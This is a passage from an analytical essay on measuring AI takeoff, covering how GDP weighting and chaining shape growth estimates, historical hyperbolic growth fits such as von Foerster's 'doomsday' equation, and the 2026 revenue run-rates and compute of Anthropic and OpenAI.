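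Christiano replied more directly, by disputing the delay on which the argument depends. In a later review of his LessWrong essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected output to accelerate first. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products quickly enough to deploy each generation and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but wasn't persuaded. The rapid growth of AI revenue since 2023 supports Christiano on how fast customers adopt new models. It doesn't settle whether output will accelerate first, since a technology can spread quickly and still be a tiny part of world output when it becomes dangerous.

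The disagreement affects how to interpret GDP growth that has not accelerated. Some people told Kokotajlo that anyone who thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should also think world GDP growth had nearly a 50% chance of reaching 8% a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was about 3%. By their reasoning, transformative AI by 2032 is now very unlikely, while by Kokotajlo's, the growth figures are only weak evidence either way.

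### Which year's prices?

GDP adds up meals, houses and computer chips by their prices. To remove inflation, statisticians calculate "real" GDP, in which only quantities change, but they still need prices to weight the quantities. The choice of prices can change whether the result grows exponentially or superexponentially.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, explains the problem in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) with an economy that makes equal amounts of apples and brass at equal prices. Then brass becomes ten times cheaper and people use five times as much of it. Output has tripled if measured at the old prices, but has risen by only 36% at the new prices, which give brass much less weight.

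A longer example shows the effect on growth classes. Suppose an economy produces 90 meals a year at $1 each. It also produces computing, whose price falls so fast that people spend less on it while using far more.

| Year | Units of computing | Spending on computing | Growth at year 0 prices | Growth at year 3 prices | Chained growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10 | | | |
| 1 | 30 | $5 | 20% | 0.03% | 11.5% |
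| 2 | 150 | $3 | 100% | 0.17% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 1,200 | $1.50 | 438% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The economy grows very fast at year 0 prices and barely at all at year 3 prices, though its growth rate rises in both cases. The last column uses chaining, the method behind official US figures since 1996. Statisticians calculate growth from each year to the next at both the earlier and the later year's prices, take the geometric mean of the two results, and multiply the yearly results together. With chaining, the same output of meals and computing grows at a constant rate, so its growth is exponential rather than superexponential.

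Wentworth's essay concludes that long-run GDP growth mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least. American real GDP has risen only about sixfold since 1960, while the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion. In *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), he adds that nearly all growth since 1984 has come from electronics when measured at 1984 prices, while at 2024 prices the electronics made before about 2004 are worth almost nothing. Contrary to some forecasters, he thinks GDP's smooth growth through earlier technological revolutions is almost no evidence that AI progress will be gradual, because GDP would also look smooth after a sudden jump in AI, as long as something stayed expensive.

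Readers disputed this in the comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*. One objected that GDP gives less weight to a cheap good because an extra unit of it is worth less. If people always spend the same fraction of their budgets on each good, real GDP tracks their welfare perfectly, however far any price falls. A good's weight falls only if people don't want much more of it when it gets cheap. The same commenter pointed out that wine made in 2058 is impossible to produce today but will be easy to produce then, and that this infinite fall in cost will hardly change anyone's life.

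The argument over 1960 prices ended in partial agreement. A rich person in 1960 might have paid the price of a hundred houses for one iPhone, but the whole country couldn't have bought millions of them at that price. Wentworth accepted that 1960 prices greatly exaggerate the gain, while current prices understate it because they ignore how valuable the first few phones would have been. He still thinks 1960 prices are the best guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, rejects old prices even for that purpose. Turning the oceans into orange juice would hugely increase output at last year's prices, but would only create a strange world with free orange juice.

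Measures of welfare and power may need different weights, because what consumers value can differ from what makes a state strong. Suppose an army spends 0.1% of national income on drones, drones become 100 times cheaper, and the army keeps its budget and buys 100 times as many. Chained GDP rises by only about half a percent, but the army's ability to win a war may rise much more.

### Exploding goods and steady GDP

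Chaining removes the arbitrary base year but leaves what Trammell calls the "deep issue" with real GDP. In a chained index, real growth at any moment is the average of every good's growth rate, weighted by that good's share of spending. This average has a consistent meaning if everyone has the same tastes and would spend the same share of their budget on each good whether the budget was large or small. But a starving person spends a much larger share on food than a billionaire does.

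Suppose the only good is food, and its output grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year once they are established. People gain something new and lose nothing, but as they get used to plentiful food, they spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth therefore falls from 5% towards 1%. If the string quartets then disappear, GDP falls and ends up lower than if nobody had invented them, although the economy produces the same amount of food.

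In a more extreme example, productivity at making every good grows hyperbolically but GDP growth stays constant. Trammell imagines an endless series of goods that become free one after another. People can get only so much satisfaction from any one good. At each moment, they spend all their money on goods that will become free within the next year. If *i* is the number of years until a good becomes free, its consumption grows at a rate of −1/(*i* log *i*), and its weight in spending is −4*i* log *i*.

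| Years until free | Growth rate per year | Weight in spending (average 1) | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.92 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 21.7 | 0.18 | 4 |

The growth rate of each good tends to infinity as its date approaches, but its weight shrinks in proportion. Growth multiplied by weight is always 4, so GDP grows at a rate of 4 a year forever. Something similar has already happened with digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*. Anyone can have unlimited copies for free, so they add nothing to growth, and readers spend their money on new books.

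*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) says that economists have understood the underlying problem since the 1970s but commonly ignore it. The paper mentions Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection that more of the goods available then could not have cured.

Explosive GDP growth is still possible. Trammell considers an economy in which robots make everything, including more robots. If a robot can build A robots a year and the economy reinvests a fraction *s* of its output, output grows at a rate of *s*A. Growth is exponential if A is fixed, superexponential while A rises, and exponential again once A reaches its physical maximum. That maximum could be very high, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But even then, new goods could hold down measured growth, so GDP may not reflect an explosion in what machines can do. Trammell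 gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will keep measured growth below ten times today's rate. His median forecast is a peak of about ten times today's rate.

### The equation that reached infinity in November 2026

The long historical record provides a rare chance to see how a claim of superexponential growth turned out. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

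N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left before a date in late 2026. This is hyperbolic growth with r very close to 2, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The curve missed the estimates by only about 7% on average. Its date for infinite population had an error of 5.5 years either way, and the paper named Friday, 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday.

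That date has now passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion, whereas the formula already gave about 54 billion for the middle of 2023. Shortly before the date, Shendruk (2026) found in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula had matched the population record until the 1990s. But the population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, just after the formula was published. Someone who checked only the total population would have needed about thirty years to notice that the growth class had changed.

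Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, using the data of his time. Their margin of error covered uncertainty in fitting the formula, but not the chance that the formula would stop applying, as it later did. They did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls their paper tongue-in-cheek, and in its final pages they propose a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to keep its population steady.

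With more data, population growth no longer fits a single curve. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) covers 10,000 BC to 2023. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BC, tripling about every three thousand years, and then superexponentially but slowly. Around 1700 the number of people added each year quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From then until 2000, growth was close to hyperbolic, following a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. He shows this by plotting the inverse of population, which falls in a straight line to zero under simple hyperbolic growth. Since 2000 the data have departed from that line.

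### Why growth might have accelerated, and whether it did

Michael Kremer offered an economic explanation of the hyperbola in 1993. More people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea, and better technology feeds more people. If technology improves in proportion to the number of people, and population rises to whatever level technology can support, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so r is 2. Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that cut several regions off from each other around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the largest region, the Old World, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

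Kremer's mechanism may also explain why growth stopped following the hyperbola. As people became richer in the twentieth century, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers at the same rate. AI could restore this feedback if output can buy more AI systems that do research, which is why some forecasters think the hyperbola is relevant again.

Economic output grew much like population for most of the record. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world GDP from AD 1 to 1973 closely follows a curve proportional to 1/τ², which corresponds to r = 1.5. Output would grow this way if population and output per person each grew in proportion to 1/τ. But AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

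Robin Hanson, an economist, explained the same history in 2000 as a sequence of exponentials. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth is exponential within each period, and the long-run acceleration comes from one-off speed-ups between periods. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's account doesn't give a date for the next speed-up, and it implies that steady growth beforehand wouldn't be evidence against one.

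In 2020 the economist David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, returned to a single equation but added random shocks, so that a boom or a plague can move the economy ahead of its path or behind it. His model builds on the observation that the economy has on average grown faster as it has become larger. Because of the shocks, the model produces a range of possible dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. It also gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043. The range accounts for the shocks and for uncertainty in the fit, but not for the possibility that the equation stops holding, as von Foerster's did. Kokotajlo thinks Roodman would agree that nobody should use these dates to forecast AI.

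Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, objected in 2020 that the early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. Historians have no censuses for most of the period and often fill gaps by assuming a growth rate, so a curve fitted to their estimates may partly reflect those assumptions. The economist Bradford DeLong's series for world GDP, which AI Impacts uses, combines population estimates with what he calls crude estimates of output per person.

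A rough calculation supports Garfinkel. Under farming, output doubled every 1,000 years, which is a growth rate of about 0.07% a year. If estimates of output at the start and end of a millennium each have a typical error of 30%, the growth rate for that millennium has a standard error of about 0.04% a year, more than half the rate itself. Hanson's account and a hyperbola differ mainly in whether growth sped up gradually within the farming era, and errors this large would make a gradual rise hard to detect.

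Better data exist for recent centuries, but they cover only one major acceleration, the Industrial Revolution. A single acceleration is consistent with hyperbolic growth, a shift from one exponential rate to a faster one, or a one-time event. The long record therefore makes another acceleration more plausible than the last fifty years alone would suggest, but it can't show what kind of growth would follow.

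### Why no company has a GDP

Official statistics divide GDP by industry and by type of spending, so AI's contribution is scattered among software, data centers, business services and everything people make with AI's help. Its direct contribution, judged by 2026 revenue, is still so small that tripling it in a year would add at most about 0.3 percentage points to world growth, which an ordinary recession could hide.

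The true addition could be smaller or larger. Econlib points out that Taylor Swift's fans would otherwise have spent most of their concert money on something else. The same applies to a family that cancels another subscription to pay for an AI model. On the other hand, free use of AI adds almost nothing to GDP, however useful it is. If a country builds a $10 billion data center with $6 billion of imported chips, its GDP rises by only $4 billion, because statisticians subtract imports.

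Of the three kinds of AI actor, only states have a GDP, because GDP measures production within a territory. The comparable measure for a company is value added, its sales minus what it buys from other firms. A company that sells $20 billion and buys $14 billion of computing power has a value added of $6 billion. If it buys $25 billion, its value added is minus $5 billion, unless statisticians count some of the computing as investment. A company that is gaining power quickly by spending heavily could therefore appear to subtract from the economy. Comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP exaggerates the company's size, because revenue includes the value of what the company buys from other firms.

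An AI system has no territory either, and statisticians count whatever it produces as the output of the company and country that use it.

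## Revenue of AI companies

Forecasters closely follow the revenue of the leading AI companies. Revenue does fairly well on the earlier tests for a usable proxy. Unlike GDP, it can be measured for a single company. It is in dollars, which have a true zero, and new figures appear often. During 2026, the press reported one for Anthropic almost every month. Revenue is also directly connected to power, because a company can spend it on computing power, staff and lobbying. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI.

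Revenue is also harder to inflate than a test score. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but customers keep paying only if they find the model useful. By August 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month.

### What revenue leaves out

Free use of a company's models earns no revenue, even if it gives the company great influence over what people read and believe. The company's own use of its models earns none either, though this may be the use that matters most. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic spends part of its computing budget on internal use of Claude. The company also wrote in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that AI might "imminently" speed up its progress enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, according to *Anthropic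 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could become much more powerful without its revenue growing.

Revenue also doesn't account for costs. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, but its operating loss was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because of $5 billion of computing power it had rented at short notice and high prices.

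Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Revenue minus that spending rose 18%, from about $6.0 billion to $7.1 billion, while revenue rose 47%. At those rates, the difference would double in a year and revenue would nearly quintuple. The difference is close to value added, which the last section described as a company's equivalent of GDP. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because some of the computing went into research that may bring in revenue later.

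When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than customers' use of AI. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

Revenue doesn't show how much a company depends on its suppliers. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) lists computing deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX worth more than $100 billion each. If one of these suppliers withdrew, Anthropic would lose power before its revenue fell. Political setbacks can also fail to show up in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than ever when the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

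### Run-rate and booked revenue

Most headlines about AI revenue give a run-rate. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, according to The Information. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a period under standard accounting rules. Anthropic's booked revenue for the third quarter was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized, while its run-rate at the end of October was about $81 billion.

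A run-rate is more up to date, but a single unusual month can distort it. The programmer Willison (2026) noted an anonymous consultant's story about a client that forgot to set usage limits and spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That mistake would have added about $6 billion for one month to Anthropic's run-rate, which was $47 billion at the time. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so most of its run-rate can change this quickly. Ehsan adds that the run-rate can vary with the holidays and may include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules.

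The run-rates that Anthropic disclosed or the press reported show very uneven growth from one to the next. Some of their dates are approximate.

| Date | Anthropic's run-rate | Yearly factor since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9 |
| Mid-February 2026 | $14 billion | About 40 |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | About 70 |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 6 |
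| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 1.7 |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 4.7 |

Anthropic's growth probably did slow between August and September, but the slowdown was temporary. Without October's figure, growth would have appeared to have nearly collapsed. The third quarter's booked revenue corresponds to a run-rate of about $68 billion in mid-August, and the rise from there to $71 billion in September also implies growth of less than twofold a year.

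### Gross and net sales

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that both methods comply with American accounting rules. The right one depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

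This is why the first section gave two figures for OpenAI. Press reports in September gave a run-rate of about $70 billion, which counted partner sales in full to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic. OpenAI's usual net method gave about $50 billion. Anthropic's run-rate at the end of September was $71 billion, which was almost the same as OpenAI's higher figure and over 40% more than the lower one.

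If a company consistently reports either gross or net revenue, the choice affects its reported growth rate only when cloud and direct sales grow at different rates. Suppose a company sells $10 billion directly and $10 billion through cloud providers, which keep half. Its gross revenue is $20 billion and its net revenue is $15 billion. If direct sales then double and cloud sales grow fivefold, gross revenue rises 3.5-fold to $70 billion and net revenue rises 3-fold to $45 billion.

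Switching methods partway through a series distorts measured growth more. In August, You and Bye put the two companies' combined run-rate at $105 billion, using OpenAI's net figure. A forecaster who extended their series with September's $70 billion for OpenAI would have found a rise of 34% in less than two months, rather than the 15% found with the net figure.

### The combined series

You and Bye's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic together form the best-known evidence that AI revenue is growing superexponentially.

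| Period | Run-rate at start | Run-rate at end | Yearly factor | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1 | 1.13 | 7.4 months |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7 | 1.55 | 5.4 months |
| 2026 to August | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5 | 2.01 | 4.1 months |

The growth rate rose by 0.42 and then by 0.47. If it kept rising by about the same amount each time, the curve would be superexponential but would never become infinite, though two increases can't establish a pattern.

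The series adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. If OpenAI's gross revenue was always 1.4 times its net revenue, as it was in September 2026, the two companies' combined gross revenue grew by yearly factors of about 3.0, 4.4 and 6.3, so growth still accelerates, but less than in the original series.

Measurement error is a bigger threat. The change in growth between 2024 and 2025 depends on three run-rates, and the middle one counts twice because it is the end point of one year's growth and the starting point of the next year's. If the errors are independent, the change is statistically significant only if the typical error in each run-rate is below about 9%. Most of the figures come from press reports, and You and Bye warn against reading too much into the exact dates and amounts.

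They also point out that growth may have been slowing within 2026. The two companies' combined run-rate nearly doubled in the three months to the end of March, reaching about $55 billion, then took about four months to nearly double again. In yearly terms, growth fell from about 11-fold to about 7-fold. Both rates are faster than in 2025, so the average for the year hides the slowdown.

### How much is just the mix of companies?

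As an earlier section showed, a total's growth rate rises if its parts grow at constant but different rates. The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic are an example. Epoch AI fitted an exponential to each company's revenue from the time it first reached $1 billion a year. It found that OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's grew 10-fold (8 to 12).

The continuous growth rates are 1.22 and 2.30. At the start of 2026 Anthropic had 30% of the combined revenue, so the combined growth rate at these fitted rates would have been

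0.70 × 1.22 + 0.30 × 2.30 = 1.55

which is 4.7-fold a year. By August, Anthropic's share was 62%. The same calculation then gives 1.89, or 6.6-fold a year. Neither company has to speed up at all for the total to accelerate this much.

But Anthropic's share rose too quickly for this to be the whole explanation. At the fitted rates, the share would have taken about 15 months to rise from 30% to 62%, whereas it took about seven. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's was growing about 10-fold a year, but the fitted rates imply about 2.9-fold.

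A fairer test starts each year with the companies' actual sizes and lets them grow at the fitted rates. The combined total would have grown by yearly factors of 3.7 in 2024, 4.4 in 2025 and 5.1 in 2026 up to August, compared with actual factors of 3.1, 4.7 and 7.5. The changing mix of companies therefore accounts for a little over a third of the rise in the growth rate. The rest came from Anthropic, whose run-rate grew sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while OpenAI grew more slowly than its fitted rate.

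### Breakpoints for each company

Epoch AI also tested whether each company's growth rate had changed, using BIC, the score that penalizes a curve for extra complexity. For OpenAI, it found the break at the end of 2023 mentioned earlier, after which revenue grew 3.2-fold a year (90% interval: 3.0 to 3.4). When it published this result in October 2025, it expected OpenAI's revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. You and Bye's figures imply that it reached about $21 billion.

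OpenAI's revenue has stayed close to this trend since then. Starting from $2 billion at the end of 2023, growth of 3.2-fold a year gives $49 billion at the end of September 2026, and OpenAI told investors that its run-rate was close to $50 billion. Growth was uneven, however. OpenAI also reported that its run-rate had grown 77% during the third quarter of 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). This implies a run-rate of about $28 billion at the end of June, so annualized growth was only 1.8-fold in the first half of 2026 and almost 10-fold in the third quarter. A breakpoint test might well have found a slowdown if run in June, and might have found a speed-up if run in October, but a plain exponential describes OpenAI's revenue over almost three years better than either result would have.

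The test worked less well on Anthropic. It found a break in July 2025, after which growth slowed from 10-fold to 7-fold a year, and the data favoured the break by about 7 to 1. Epoch AI called the evidence weak, and within months Anthropic was growing faster than ever. Epoch AI had expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI in August 2026, or in December if the slower trend continued. You and Bye's figures show Anthropic ahead by about April.

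The companies' own forecasts were further off. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic was projecting growth of fourfold or less for 2026, but its run-rate grew ninefold in ten months. Anthropic's run-rate rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $81 billion in October 2026, an average of about 11-fold a year, which is within the original interval of 8 to 12. Its long-run record is therefore also compatible with exponential growth, with a large burst in the first half of 2026 and slower growth afterward.

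### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments replaced press estimates with the company's own accounts, though those for 2026 are unaudited. At an investor event in mid-October, Anthropic gave rounded revenue figures of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, which imply quarterly growth of 147% and then 45%. The exact figures in the amendment of 2 November imply growth of 144% and then 47%, a slowdown of about the same size.

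| Quarter | Booked revenue | Yearly factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | About $0.2 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.382 billion | 13 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | 12 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | 36 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | 4.6 |

The 2024 figure comes from a ratio in Anthropic's original filing, which described third-quarter revenue as 86 times that of late 2024 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). Growth was close to exponential for over a year. The yearly growth factor then nearly tripled for one quarter, before falling well below its starting level. *Anthropic, First Read* also notes that the third quarter was the first in which revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before ($5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion), so the revenue curve bent downward that quarter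 even on a plot with a linear scale.

Anthropic expects its run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply, and warns investors of this in the filing. Companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to list every risk, so the warning is only mild evidence that growth will slow. The run-rate rose 14% in October, about the same annualized rate as in the third quarter, so growth had not slowed further by then.

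### How the answer depends on the last month

The conclusion about the combined series changes several times depending on its end date. For the end of June 2026, the table uses $28 billion for OpenAI and about $57 billion for Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is the geometric mean of its reported $50 billion around the start of June and $65 billion at the end of July.

| Series ends | Latest period | Yearly factor | Period before | Yearly factor | Growth seems to be |
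|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 (OpenAI only) | 2024 | 3 | 2023 | More than 10 | Slowing |
| End of 2025 | 2025 | 4.7 | 2024 | 3.1 | Speeding up |
| March 2026 | First quarter | 11 | 2025 | 4.7 | Speeding up |
| June 2026 | Second quarter | 5.7 | First quarter | 11 | Slowing |
| September 2026 | Third quarter | 4.1 | Second quarter | 5.7 | Slowing |
| September 2026 | Year so far | 6.4 | 2025 | 4.7 | Speeding up |

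The last two rows give different results from the same data. Quarterly comparisons show growth slowing through 2026, to a pace slightly below that of 2025, while yearly comparisons still show acceleration because the first quarter was so fast. A forecaster interested in the long trend would give more weight to the yearly figures, and one interested in the next six months should probably give more weight to the quarterly ones.

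The combined run-rate has to reach about $141 billion by the end of December, counting OpenAI's revenue net, for 2026 to match 2025's growth factor of 4.7. It was about $121 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic added $10 billion in October. If the December total is well below $141 billion, the yearly growth rate will have risen only once since 2024.

### A temporary surge, or growth that doesn't saturate?

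You and Bye offer two readings of the acceleration. The first is that it was temporary. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, AI agents that write software became good enough for many companies to rely on, and revenue jumped as those companies adopted them. OpenAI had a similar jump earlier, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 lifted its revenue from about $28 million in 2022 to more than $1 billion a year during 2023, and its growth then fell to threefold. On this reading, AI revenue growth will slow again, eventually to the 20 to 30% a year of a mature technology company.

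The other reading is that each new level of capability opens up new work for AI, so it doesn't saturate its market as earlier technologies did. Coding agents would then be one step toward automating most of the economy, and revenue could keep growing at several hundred percent a year for much longer. You and Bye don't choose between the two readings. They think the answer depends partly on how much revenue growth comes from progress (better models) and how much from diffusion (more people adopting existing models). Growth from diffusion slows after a few years, while growth from progress can continue for as long as researchers keep improving the models.

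Customer data help somewhat to separate the two. According to Rijo, customers Anthropic already had in September 2025 were paying it about nine times as much a year later. Its total revenue grew about twelvefold, so if the ninefold figure covers all of those customers, they still brought in roughly three quarters of revenue, and new customers were not the main source of growth. This counts against the simplest version of diffusion, in which revenue grows because new customers sign up. It doesn't rule out diffusion inside companies, where a tool can spread from a few programmers to the whole staff without the model getting any better.

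A breakdown of revenue by type of work would be more useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a run-rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026, more than double its level at the start of the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). It therefore accounted for at least about a quarter of the $5 billion that Anthropic's run-rate gained in those six weeks. Coding as a whole surely contributed more, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their coding tools. If revenue from coding levels off and revenue from law, finance or science then takes over, the second reading will look better, but if nothing replaces it, the first will.

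The slowdown in mid-2026 fits the idea of a temporary surge, but a shortage of computing power could also have caused it. Deutscher reports that demand for hardware was higher than Anthropic had expected, which is why it paid so much for capacity at short notice. A company's growth will slow if it can't serve all its customers, even if demand is still accelerating. But Anthropic was cutting prices at the same time, and a company has little reason to do that when demand far exceeds what it can serve. If growth picks up again once the capacity Anthropic has ordered comes online, that would favour the shortage explanation.

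OpenAI's 77% growth in the same quarter makes it less likely that the market as a whole is saturated. Some customers may have switched from Claude to OpenAI's models, in which case Anthropic's slowdown had more to do with competition than with the limits of demand. The two companies' combined revenue is a better measure of demand, because switching between them hardly changes it.

You and Bye suggest watching whether revenue triples again by August 2027, to more than $300 billion a year. That would be surprising under the surge reading, since growth should be falling towards twofold by then. But tripling would not show that growth is superexponential, because growth would still be slower than in any year since 2024, and the result would fit a long exponential with a burst in the middle at least as well as an accelerating curve.

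### Valuations and spending commitments

Some forecasters might prefer to measure a company by its valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion by around the start of June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. The valuation rose 2.5-fold in under four months, while the revenue run-rate rose about 3.6-fold, so the ratio of valuation to run-rate fell from about 27 to about 19.

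In November, the top of the price range for Anthropic's shares valued the company at about $1.02 trillion, or 13 times its run-rate revenue. Ehsan adds that bankers expected about $1.5 trillion, or 19 times, counting shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Valuation growth is a poor guide to acceleration because it depends on which shares are counted. Valuations also reflect investors' guesses, based on past revenue, about whether revenue will keep accelerating, so using them as evidence of acceleration would be circular.

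Spending commitments show what a company expects to need. Anthropic's contracts and leases totaled $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the next one, eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due within a year of the end of September, about half of the total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments equal almost nine tenths of October's $81 billion revenue run-rate.

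These sums are unsuitable for measuring growth because a few contracts make up most of the total, so the trend depends on their signing dates. They also only partly count as power, since each contract is an obligation as well as a resource. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments are cancellable or conditional, but some of its other contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

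## Computing power

AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing power, usually called compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, more than half of its revenue for the quarter. Some forecasters therefore measure the chips instead of the money.

Chips are physical objects, so forecasters can count them in several independent ways. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's accounts to estimate how many chips the company has sold. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Customs records help show where chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Forecasters can also check chip counts against how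 much power data centers can draw, which OpenAI has disclosed for its own.

Compute is also easy to divide among actors, at least in principle. Two companies can use the same algorithm at once, but an hour of a chip's time goes to only one of them.

An actor's compute limits how large a model it can train and how many AI workers it can run. With a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a company could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). After training, each running copy of a model needs chip time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the world could soon run at most about 2 billion AI agents, assuming they all use cheap models.

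A count of chips doesn't show who controls them, which tasks they suit, or how efficiently a company's algorithms use them. Each omission can distort the measured growth rate as well as the total.

### Five quantities called compute

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

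Even with a common unit, "growth in AI compute" can refer to at least five quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of one training run | All the calculations that go into training one model | About 5-fold since 2020, for leading language models |
| Chip sales | Computing power of the chips sold in one quarter | About 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| Total stock | Computing power of all the chips sold so far | About 3-fold in 2025 |
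| One company's capacity | Computing power the company owns or rents | About 4-fold for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 |
| Effective compute | Compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms | About 10-fold |

The last figure is the estimate by Genewein and colleagues from the first section, and the others come from Epoch AI.

Training runs are measured in total calculations, and capacity in calculations per second. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 H100s would take almost three months to complete a run of that size, and OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would take five days.

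The compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than computing capacity if companies increase training time or the fraction of their chips they use, but neither can increase forever. Data on training runs is also becoming scarcer, because the leading companies have published little about their models' training since early 2025.

### How sales can slow while the stock multiplies

Sales add to the stock, so growth in sales can fall sharply while the stock is still multiplying. In this example, the stock consists of everything sold since year 1:

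| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
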